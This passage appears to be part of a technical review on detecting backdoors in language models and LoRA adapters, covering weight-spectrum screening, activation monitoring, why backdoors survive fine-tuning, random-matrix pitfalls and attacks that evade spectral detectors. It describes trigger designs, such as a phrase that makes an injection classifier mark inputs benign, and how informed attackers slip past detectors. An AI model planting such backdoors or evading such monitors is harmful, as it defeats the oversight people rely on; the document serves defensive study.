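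The defender may also lack access to the training data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without revealing their data, so no central defender can compute the covariance. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) has each participant run the 2018 scoring method on its own examples, which relies on participants to do so honestly. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) suppresses 18 directions of the activations while the model is in use, without changing the training data or the weights. It needs that many because several triggers spread their effect over several directions. The defender finds these directions by comparing clean activations with compromised ones, which requires examples of both.

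## Can a model's weights alone show that it was tampered with?

Most people who use open models never see the training data. They download a finished model, or an adapter (a small file that changes how an existing model behaves), from a public site such as Hugging Face. If the download contains a backdoor, they have neither the poisoned examples nor the trigger, so they can't filter the training data, but they can inspect the weights.

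IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has a reference set of models to compare against. On large, complex architectures, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Methods that search for the trigger itself needed far more computation but were arguably the most successful, especially as the models grew. Theoretical results also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors stay hidden from any efficient inspection.

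Some early weight tests were simple. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) averaged the weights in each row of a classifier's last layer, which has one row per class, and found that the row for the attacker's target class was shifted relative to the others.

Many downloads are now LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds an update ΔW = BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 16, the update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and it has at most 16 non-zero singular values.

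### From a noise-like bulk to a heavy tail

Before training, a layer's weights are random and its spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney described how training changes the spectrum in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019). Small deviations appear at the bulk edge, then a few eigenvalues separate from the bulk as spikes. As correlations between weights get stronger, the bulk decays until the spectrum has a heavy tail, with no clear edge between noise and signal. In a final phase, called rank collapse, too much regularisation destroys most of the layer's information. Martin and Mahoney speculated that all large, well-optimised networks reach the heavy-tailed phase.

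In a heavy tail, the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^(−α), so α determines how fast the number of eigenvalues above a given level falls as that level rises. Doubling the level halves the number if α = 2 and divides it by eight if α = 4. Martin and Hinrichs note that the individual weights nearly always fit a Laplace distribution, which has too few extreme values to be heavy-tailed, so the large eigenvalues come from correlations between weights.

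WeightWatcher, a free program, fits this power law to each layer and reports α. According to Martin and Hinrichs, α lies between 2 and 6 for 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks. They regard 2 as ideal and lower values as a sign of overfitting. The fit requires choosing where the tail begins, and they show a layer for which two starting points fit almost equally well. Another study found no power laws in network weights, which they attribute to its not estimating the starting point and α together. The shape of the matrix also affects α, so comparing layers of different proportions can be misleading.

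Martin and Hinrichs write that these measurements predict trends in the test accuracy of published models, without using any data. That could help someone choose between models, but it is a poor basis for detecting an attack, because attackers try to leave test accuracy unchanged. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained one adapter on clean data and another on the same data plus 25 poisoned examples. The trigger worked every time on the poisoned adapter, but both adapters scored 95.7% on the ordinary test set, so even a perfect predictor of test accuracy could not distinguish them.

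### Screening adapters by the shape of their spectrum

A detector therefore has to look for traces of the backdoor itself. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, expected a backdoor to concentrate an adapter's update in few directions, because it is a simple rule that links a trigger to a response. They computed five features from the attention matrices of one layer:

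- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared singular values
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

The last three describe only the shape of the update. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a top share of 0.8, and so do 16, 2 and 2, although the norm has doubled.

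The detector compares each feature with its average over 400 clean Llama-3.2-3B adapters, trained on eight data sets that include instructions, mathematics and code. A logistic regression combines the results, with weights of 0.45 for kurtosis, 0.35 for the top share and 0.15 for the two measures of size together. In the training data for the 100 poisoned adapters, 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples contained a trigger, which was either a rare token or a particular phrase or pattern.

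The detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean test adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones, an accuracy of 97%. One false alarm in 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

The paper's first version adds together the updates of the four attention matrices, even though these matrices don't all have the same shape in Llama-3.2-3B. It also includes a worked example with numbers that no matrix could have. The largest singular value is 8.5, which is 92% of the sum of all the singular values, so the sum is about 9.2. The example gives a Frobenius norm of 12.3, but the Frobenius norm can never exceed that sum.

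A later version treats the four matrices individually and reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned test adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Calibration requires labelled clean and poisoned adapters from each model family, because the features depend more on the family than on poisoning.

The later version also gives more direct evidence of what the detector might be responding to. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the top singular direction of one matrix into a ranked list of 20 tokens and looked for the attacker's output, a variant of "HACK". It never appeared in the lists from clean adapters. With 5% poisoning its average position was 4.75, but with 1% poisoning it was almost always absent.

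Neither version shows that the detector works on new kinds of attack. The test adapters in the first version used the same two types of trigger as the training adapters, and the later version leaves other attack strategies to future work.

### Screening adapters by the size of the update

Lelle found almost the opposite pattern. His adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier that flags prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it. The backdoor made the classifier label any input as benign if it started with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a technical standard.

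He compared four clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones, each trained on 546 clean examples and 15 to 24 poisoned ones. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, he computed the Frobenius norm of the update, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. The standard deviation of each adapter's 196 norms separated the two groups perfectly. The table gives the AUROC of several features on this model and two others.

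| Feature | Type | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the norms | Size | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average norm | Size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy, MLP matrices | Shape | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Average entropy, all matrices | Shape | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

MLP matrices belong to the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Other measures of singular value concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64 on Qwen 1.5B.

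The perfect separation on Qwen 1.5B is unlikely to be luck, since an uninformative feature would rank all four clean adapters below all 30 poisoned ones about once in 46,000 tries. The threshold is much less certain. The highest clean value was 1.052 and the lowest poisoned value 1.062 (in units of 10⁻⁴). The clean values span 0.028, nearly three times that gap, although Lelle describes the gap as about ten times their spread. If clean adapters differ only by chance, a fifth one has a one in five chance of exceeding the highest of the first four, so a threshold set at that maximum has an expected false alarm rate of 20%.

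On Qwen 7B, the best of the 19 features reached an AUROC of 0.697 and detected nine of the 19 poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, affected the norms more than the poisoning did. The average shift from poisoning was about four standard deviations of the clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but only a quarter of a standard deviation on the 7B model.

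The Llama result is weak evidence because there were only three adapters in each group. With groups this small, an uninformative feature would separate them perfectly by chance, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

### Size or shape?

Lelle overstates his results when he concludes that they decisively reject the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction. On Qwen 1.5B, the entropy of the MLP updates was lower in poisoned adapters, as the idea predicts, and had an AUROC of 0.917. Size was the better signal on that model, but on the 7B model the two were about equally weak.

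The two studies also measured different matrices. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used only attention matrices, while Lelle found that poisoning increased the norms of MLP matrices by 1.9–2.9% and those of attention matrices by just 0.4–1.4%. The attacks differed too. Teaching a model to write "HACKED" may require a strong new direction that points towards that word. Lelle's backdoor might not require one, because it only had to switch between two answers that the classifier already gave.

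Lelle controlled the training conditions more carefully, giving the clean and poisoned adapters in each comparison the same task, clean data, rank and number of training steps. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had many more clean adapters, and more varied ones, but they don't say in the first version of their paper whether the poisoned adapters matched them in task and training settings. If the adapters didn't match, the detector could be responding to differences in task or settings.

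Neither study's clean group was designed to include adapters that had learned a harmless extra rule, such as answering in French whenever a message starts with "Bonjour". Learning any extra rule might enlarge or concentrate an update, so it isn't clear that either detector responds to backdoors in particular.

Ordinary training choices can easily affect the measurement more than tampering does. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and recalibrate the threshold, but may not know the learning rate or the length of training, neither of which Lelle varied.

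He instead recommends a behavioural test that runs the adapter on a list of possible triggers and checks whether any of them changes its answers unusually often. The test's threshold carried over to both other models. However, the test could barely tell clean adapters from poisoned ones when no phrase on the list resembled the trigger.

### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning added

A defender can also use the weights to decide what to watch for while the model is running. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. The top singular vectors of the difference are the directions in which fine-tuning changed a layer's output the most.

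The WeightWatch method takes the top 20 output directions from two matrices in every layer. For each token, it computes the cosine between the activation and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values seen in normal use. It flags an input that produces a value outside this range, then widens the range to include that value. The defender doesn't need examples of the backdoor.

After n − 1 normal inputs, the next normal input has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in any given direction. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% requires about 256,000 inputs. In practice the rate can be lower, because one unusual input may set records in many directions at once.

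Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on language models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests, using nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of the nine, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations, with false alarm rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, and only 27% before the model began to answer. (The paper's text gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine.) The ninth trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which often occur in normal conversations, so Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these words had already widened the range WeightWatch treats as normal. Different trigger words gave much better results.

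The widening also means that the same trigger might not raise a second alarm, unless the defender undoes the change after the first one.

In one of the poisoned models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest had the twelfth-largest singular value in its matrix. A backdoor therefore doesn't have to be the largest component of the update, and a test of the largest singular value alone could miss it.

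WeightWatch can't identify a backdoor from the weights alone, because harmless fine-tuning also produces top singular vectors. When Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models, the most extreme ones showed traces of ordinary training, such as emoji in Qwen and prompts for the image generator Midjourney in all three. They point out that this kind of audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

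### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Even a user who trains an adapter on clean data can end up with a compromised model if the base model was already poisoned. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, explain why the backdoor often survives. They analyse a single linear layer whose weights become W + sΔW, where W is poisoned, ΔW is the clean update and s is a scaling factor. For an input with the trigger, W favours the attacker's answer and ΔW should favour the correct one. The correct answer wins if s exceeds

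(ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_W / σ_Δ)

where σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW. The number ρ_bd measures how strongly W pulls towards the attacker's answer, relative to the most it could. The number ρ_eff measures how strongly the update supports the correct answer, minus the most that the trigger can weaken that support. (The paper assumes that the attacker's pull is at least ρ_bd, but the proof needs it to be at most ρ_bd. The formula is correct if ρ_bd is the exact strength.)

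Suppose W's largest singular value is 20 times that of the update, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_eff is 0.25. The scaling factor then has to exceed 40. Lelle's adapters used a factor of 1. Luong and Chen found that the largest singular values of LoRA updates were far smaller than those of the original weights in every layer they examined.

To test the threshold, s was increased after training in a LLaMA model that classifies film reviews. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as predicted. Very large factors, such as 128, also reduced accuracy on clean reviews.

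The proposed remedy, RoRA, randomly drops some of the original weights during training, so that the update must learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the update and the singular directions of W, and finally scales the update until its largest singular value matches W's. The table shows some of the attack success rates, in per cent, after training on clean data. The trigger is either a rare word or a fixed sentence, and the grammar task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English.

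| Task | Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | Word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | Word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 6.5 |
| Film reviews | LLaMA | Word | 33.7 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Grammar | LLaMA | Word | 100 | 100 | 30.2 |
| Grammar | RoBERTa | Sentence | 98.3 | 99.8 | 74.9 |

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but attack success on the grammar task still stayed above 98% for all three models and both triggers, so low rank can't be the whole explanation, as Luong and Chen argue. Their evidence about overlapping directions is weaker. Against the sentence trigger on film reviews, the overlap penalty alone left attack success at 94% for RoBERTa and 98% for LLaMA, while dropping weights alone reduced it to 66% and 13%.

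Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite Luong and Chen's work for the claim that a backdoor dominates an adapter's update. But Luong and Chen analysed adapters trained only on clean data, and the backdoor was in the base model.

Screening an adapter can't reveal a backdoor that is already in the base model. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base doesn't help either, because subtracting the weights removes everything they share, including the backdoor. The defender would have to examine the base model's full weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor on full weights instead of differences, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others.

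## Where do random matrix predictions fail on real networks?

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes matrices with independent entries of equal variance and few extreme values, in the limit of infinite size. Activations and trained weights don't fully meet any of these conditions, so the law can fail even without an attack. The usual result is a false alarm, because ordinary data produce eigenvalues outside the predicted bulk.

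### Neighbouring tokens are not independent samples

A language model's activations at neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average dot product between activations at different token distances in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Pythia families. The correlations extended over many tokens and were generally stronger in deeper layers. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the next activation, whereas 500 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would account for 12%.

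A sample of n correlated activations is therefore worth fewer than n independent ones. In a simple model of this, each coordinate is noise with variance 1, and its correlation between tokens k steps apart is r^k. Hisakado and Kaneko (2023), in *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series*, calculated the average squared eigenvalue for such noise. With the aspect ratio c = p/n, it is

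1 + c(1 + r²)/(1 − r²)

instead of the usual 1 + c. By this measure, the n samples are worth only n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²) independent ones.

The table applies this to p = 1,000 coordinates and n = 4,000 tokens. The standard law gives a bulk edge of 2.25 for these values. The last two columns follow from the generalised law for correlated samples in *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (Burda and Jarosz, 2021).

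| Correlation between neighbours (r) | Equivalent independent samples | Actual bulk edge | Noise eigenvalues above 2.25, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2,400 | 2.89 | about 60 |
| 0.8 | 878 | 5.01 | about 140 |
| 0.9 | 420 | 8.15 | about 145 |

A defender who treats 4,000 samples as independent when r is 0.8 would mistake about 140 eigenvalues of pure noise for signals. Using the effective sample size of 878 in the standard formula helps, but the resulting edge of 4.27 is still too low because 878 is chosen to match the average squared eigenvalue, not the largest eigenvalue.

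Correlations in text can also fade more slowly, as a power of the distance. Hisakado and Kaneko considered a correlation of 1/(k + 1)^γ at distance k and showed that the average squared eigenvalue becomes infinite when γ is 1/2 or less. For γ between 1/2 and 1, the sum of the correlations diverges and the largest eigenvalue grows roughly as n^(1−γ), so the bulk has no fixed edge. With γ = 3/4, for example, the largest eigenvalue doubles every time n increases 16-fold. Their conclusion that it stays finite for any γ above 1/2 is therefore wrong in this range.

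Cagnetta and Acevedo found that some of the correlation comes from the average activation of each text, which a defender can subtract. To remove the rest, *Ratio-consistent estimation for long range dependent Toeplitz covariance* (2020) whitens the data over time before computing principal components. This assumes that all coordinates have the same pattern of correlation over time, but some features of a language model stay active much longer than others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale for this reason. Taking one token from each of many documents avoids the correlation entirely, but cannot be used to monitor a single answer.

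### Windows much shorter than the activation

The effect is larger in short windows, such as the 30 tokens that EigenTrack uses. For noise with 4,096 coordinates, each of variance σ², a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens raises the largest non-zero eigenvalue from about 161σ² to 1,090σ² and lowers the smallest from about 114σ² to 15σ². One direction then accounts for 26% of the variance, although the data contain no signal. When a window has far fewer tokens than coordinates, its spectrum mostly reflects how similar the tokens are.

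A random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus fresh noise, is an extreme case. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The path's projections onto the leading principal components were smooth cosine curves that could pass for a meaningful trend. The variance of the kth component is roughly proportional to 1/k², so the first component holds about 61% of the total. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) gives a milder example with 100 observations of 100 unrelated series, half random walks and half white noise. Three components seemed to explain 38% of the variance.

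EigenTrack can still work in these conditions because its classifier learns from labelled examples.

### Noise with unequal variance

If some directions are naturally noisier than others, the bulk is wider than the standard law predicts. A generalised Marchenko–Pastur law covers this case, and Yao (2011), in *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series*, extends it to data with correlations over time. For independent samples whose population covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_p, the upper edge of the bulk is the smallest value of

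1/s + (1/n) · [λ₁/(1 − λ₁s) + … + λ_p/(1 − λ_ps)]

for s between 0 and 1/λ_max. If every λ equals σ², this gives the familiar σ²(1 + √c)².

Suppose 900 of 1,000 directions have variance 2/3 and the other 100 have variance 4, so the average variance is 1. With 4,000 samples, the upper edge of the sample covariance eigenvalues is at 5.54. The standard Marchenko-Pastur law with σ² = 1 puts it at 2.25, so all 100 noisier directions look like outliers.

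No single value of σ² fixes this. Fitting the law to the lower part of the spectrum gives σ² ≈ 2/3 and an edge of 1.5, which is even worse. Raising σ² to 2.46 puts the edge in the right place but hides anomalies in directions with less noise. For example, an extra variance of 1.5 in one of those directions would produce a sample eigenvalue of 2.27. It would be easy to see in the gap between the two groups of noise eigenvalues, but a test that flags only eigenvalues above 5.54 would miss it.

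The choice of σ² matters in practice. Ettori uses the law to compress networks and takes the starting value for σ² from a quantile of the observed eigenvalues. Quantiles near the median worked best, and higher ones removed too many directions and reduced accuracy.

The generalised law needs the population eigenvalues, which a defender doesn't know. Burda and Jarosz developed a way to correct the sample eigenvalues using only the data and a known correlation between samples. However, the corrected eigenvalues describe everything in the data, including any attack, so a defender can't use them to tell whether a large eigenvalue is natural.

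### A few very large entries

A single extreme number can also create an outlier eigenvalue. In a table of 4,000 activations with 1,000 coordinates of variance 1, one entry of size x adds about x²/4,000 to the variance of its coordinate. An entry of about 45 is enough to cross the detection threshold of 0.5. An entry of 100 adds 2.5 and produces an eigenvalue of 3.85, the same as a spike of that strength shared by thousands of activations. The two cases can be told apart by the eigenvector, which points almost entirely along one coordinate when a single entry is the cause.

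Entries this large are practically impossible in Gaussian data but normal in heavy-tailed data. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, the largest of four million entries usually exceeds 100. This is why the version of the law that Berlyand and colleagues use requires a finite fourth moment, which is the average fourth power of an entry. If the tails are heavier but the variance is still finite, most eigenvalues still follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, but the largest ones depend on the largest entries. *Large sample autocovariance matrices of linear processes with heavy tails* (2020) therefore analyses the largest eigenvalues separately from the rest.

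Trained weights can have the same problem. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, trained small networks long enough for test accuracy to rise and then fall while training accuracy stayed near 100%. At each stage they shuffled the entries of every weight matrix, fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law with WeightWatcher, and counted the eigenvalues beyond the edge. They call these eigenvalues Correlation Traps, and found few or none until test accuracy began to fall.

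In one overfitted digit classifier, Prakash and Martin found an average of 38.2 outliers over 50 shuffles. Subtracting each layer's mean weight reduced this to 36.4. Setting the largest weights to zero, one for each outlier, reduced it to 22.8. They conclude that the outliers are more complex than a few large weights.

But shuffling destroys every correlation between rows and columns, so only the values of the weights can produce an outlier. Another of their tests supports this. They drew each entry at random from the layer's weights, with replacement, which makes the entries independent. The average count in the overfitted stage was 33.8, compared with 34.0 for shuffling. The outliers that remained after the largest weights were gone probably came from the next largest weights. The count may be a good sign of overfitting, but it doesn't measure correlations, despite the name.

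### Finite size and tests of fit

Of the law's assumptions, infinite matrix size causes the least trouble. The Tracy–Widom correction for finite size shifts the expected top eigenvalue of a 30-token window by about 1%, whereas a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens raises it almost sevenfold. The correction also depends on all the law's other assumptions.

The usual p-values of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are unreliable for checking whether a spectrum fits the law. The test measures the largest gap between an observed distribution and a theoretical one, and its p-values assume independent observations. Eigenvalues of one matrix repel each other, so they are spaced more evenly than independent draws. Prakash and Martin ran the test on 1,000 matrices of pure Gaussian noise, and every p-value was above 0.99, whereas a calibrated test would have produced values spread evenly between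 0 and 1. A p-value near 1 is therefore no sign of an unusually good fit, and the test can miss real departures from the law. Prakash and Martin instead ran the whole fitting procedure on 1,000 simulated matrices of the same size and compared the results with those for the real weights.

### The shape of a layer

The shape of a layer's weight matrix also complicates comparisons between layers. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined how shape affects the tail exponent α, which WeightWatcher reports for each layer. Eigenvalues are most spread out in square matrices and more concentrated in long, narrow ones.

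The bias is large enough to matter even for pure noise. The Hill estimator, a standard way to measure α, gives about 2.1 for a large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries when applied to the top half of the eigenvalues. It gives about 3.8 for a Gaussian matrix with the proportions of a 512 × 100 matrix, the shape of the last layer in one of their image classifiers. The square matrix thus has nearly the value of 2 that Martin and Hinrichs consider ideal, without any training.

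The proposed correction, FARMS, cuts every weight matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions, pools their eigenvalues and estimates α from the pool. Hu and colleagues tested it by using α to decide how much to prune each layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights removed, FARMS lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 96.0 to 79.4. This suggests that FARMS makes α more comparable across layers, but they didn't test it on tampered models.

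Splitting a matrix into blocks also makes weak signals harder to detect. If a signal is spread evenly over a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, its singular value in a 500 × 500 block is half as large, while the largest singular value of the noise falls by only 29%. With noise of variance 1, the signal becomes detectable in the full matrix when its singular value there reaches 31.6, but that value must reach 44.7 for the signal to be detectable in the blocks.

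### Outliers that are learned features

Even a correctly calculated edge doesn't separate anomalies from what the network was meant to learn. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. For each weight matrix, they measured how closely the input direction of each singular value matched an eigenvector of the covariance of the layer's input activations.

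Directions outside the bulk matched best. In one BERT layer with 768 input coordinates, the cosine exceeded 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best match of a random direction. Removing the largest 10% of singular values from all matrices of one type clearly increased Pythia's prediction error. The outliers are therefore largely features the model uses, so a detector that treats them as signs of tampering would flag any well-trained model.

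Small singular values can be important too. In some matrices, Staats and colleagues found outliers below the bulk as well as above it. Removing the smallest 10% of singular values from Pythia's MLP matrices did more damage than removing some groups from the middle of the spectrum. In BERT, removing the smallest 10% before fine-tuning on a question-answering task had almost no effect on final accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues suggest that pruning these values could also undo a model's safety training, but they didn't test this.

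A defence that inspects only the largest singular values could therefore overlook some of what fine-tuning changed. Discarding everything inside the bulk is also risky. Berlyand and colleagues found that a pruning method based directly on the bulk edge was too coarse for modern image classifiers. With 70% of the weights removed, it reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a method that used the law only to guide how much to prune from each layer.

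### Baselines made from the data

Instead of trusting a formula, a defender can scramble the data and see what spectrum remains. The result depends on what the scrambling preserves.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all entries of a matrix | Every value, including extreme ones | All row and column structure, including differences in variance |
| Shuffle each coordinate across samples | Each coordinate's values and variance | Correlations between coordinates, order in time, differences in variance between samples |
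| Flip the sign of each entry at random | The size and position of every entry | The sign patterns that form correlations |

All three keep extreme values, so an outlier caused by one huge entry also appears in the baseline and doesn't raise a false alarm. Unequal variance is harder to handle. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) gives an example with one real signal in noise of unequal variance, where shuffling each coordinate led to selecting eleven components. Random sign flips still work in such cases because they leave the noisier entries in place.

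None of the three keeps the correlation between neighbouring tokens, so they all underestimate the edge for a sliding window. Shifting each coordinate's sequence by a different random number of tokens, wrapping around at the end, would mostly preserve that correlation while breaking the links between coordinates.

Shuffling can also hide real signals. Dobriban (2017) proved in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* that, in certain models, shuffling each coordinate across samples reliably finds large components but misses smaller ones. Shuffling breaks up a signal but leaves its variance in the data as extra noise. With 1,000 coordinates and 4,000 samples, a spike of strength 1,000 spread evenly over the coordinates raises the variance of each from 1 to 2. This raises the edge of the shuffled data's spectrum from 2.25 to 4.5, so the method misses a second spike of strength 2, whose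 sample eigenvalue is 3.38.

Calibration on clean data preserves more of the data's structure than any of these baselines. The defender computes the top eigenvalue for many clean windows and sets the alarm threshold near the highest values. The baseline then includes dependence, unequal variance and heavy tails. If the clean windows are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones, setting the threshold at the highest of 99 clean values gives an expected false alarm rate of 1%.

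The threshold is valid only for data similar to the data it was set on, and even the position in a text matters. Lubana and colleagues found that correlations between activations depend on how far into a text they occur, and that activations vary in more independent ways as the text goes on. A threshold set on the first hundred tokens of clean documents may therefore be wrong for the thousandth token of another clean document.

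## What happens when the attacker knows the spectral defence?

Calibrating a detector on clean data sets its false alarm rate but doesn't determine how many attacks it will catch, because attackers choose their own inputs. An attacker who knows which statistic the detector computes can search for inputs that fool the network while keeping that statistic in its normal range.

The high dimensionality of images helps the attacker. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, which a detector reduces to one score. For a small change to the image, keeping a smooth score constant rules out only one of the 3,072 directions. Even a detector that tests many directions can leave many others untested. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector ignores the first 2,499 principal components and examines only the rest. If the network were equally sensitive in all directions, a change confined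 to the ignored components would need to be only 11% longer than an unrestricted one to have the same effect.

A detector is hard to evade only if nearly every change that alters the network's answer also shifts the statistic the detector measures. In Darabi and colleagues' simulation of EigenShield, for instance, more attacks succeeded as the perturbations aligned more closely with the directions the filter keeps.

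### Ten detectors re-examined in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-evaluated ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows the method but not the trained detector, and one who knows everything about it. Six detectors did much worse than reported even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. Against the attacker who knows everything, five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

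Three of the ten detectors relied on principal components. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector failed on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that were not designed to evade it, and attacks that left the low-variance components unchanged also bypassed it.

Bhagoji and colleagues had tried to force attackers into the leading principal components by building a classifier that uses only those. A small network that kept 25 of MNIST's 784 components was nearly three times harder to fool than one that kept them all. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool, and projecting its images onto the leading components didn't improve it. Restricting attackers to the high-variance directions helps little if changes in those directions are enough to change the classifier's answer.

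The third defence, by Li and Li, applied a chain of classifiers to the principal components of successive layers and accepted an image only if every classifier did. Li and Li reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Against the stronger attack on MNIST, that classifier caught 62% with a 37% false alarm rate. The whole chain was unusable even without attempts to evade it, because it flagged 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

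### Later tests of Mahalanobis and frequency methods

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Mahalanobis detector a year later. The paper tested an informed attacker only by generating meaningless images with a small Mahalanobis distance, not by disguising changes to real photographs. It also described an attacker's knowledge of the class means and covariance matrix as a strong assumption, since computing them requires information about the training data.

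*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) tested ordinary adversarial examples. The informed attacker could change every pixel value by up to a tenth of its range, and the detectors had a false alarm rate of 10%. The attack fooled the network and evaded the Mahalanobis detector almost every time on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and very often on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It failed on MNIST, but this is weak evidence of robustness, because the search took only 20 steps and researchers often allow changes three times as large on MNIST.

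Rojas explains the failures geometrically. The Mahalanobis detector examines only the network's activations, so it misses a changed image whose activations resemble those of clean images. His own detector also takes the image into account by comparing the network's activations with predictions from smaller networks trained on clean images. This detector limited the attacker to about 20% success on SVHN but failed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

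*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies a reversed attack, which changes an image until people can't recognise it while the network keeps its original, correct answer. With a 5% false alarm rate, the Mahalanobis detector flagged every such image from a CIFAR-10 network when the attacker ignored the detector, and none when the attacker took it into account. The informed attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time, with changes just as large. Detection also fell to 0% for versions of the detector that used another layer or a separate covariance matrix for each class. The reversed attack may be easier to hide than an ordinary one, because it can change the image a lot and doesn't have to change the answer.

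One test turned out better for the defender. *ODDR* (2023) describes a defence against adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns that cover part of an image, that looks for fragments that differ statistically from the rest of the picture. It also tests a patch forced to resemble clean fragments. The patch's Mahalanobis distances no longer stood out, but the patch also stopped fooling the network. The patch had to match the average statistics of clean fragments closely, which may be more than it needs to escape detection, so an attacker with a looser constraint might do better.

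Tests against an attacker who knows the defence are rarer for frequency methods. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports very high accuracy with simple frequency features, but it tests them against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that target the classifier and ignore any detector. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Khakhi and colleagues, 2021) reports 99% accuracy against FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, but 50% against more sophisticated attacks on ImageNet, which is no better than guessing if half of the images are clean. Both the attacks and the data set changed, so either could explain the drop.

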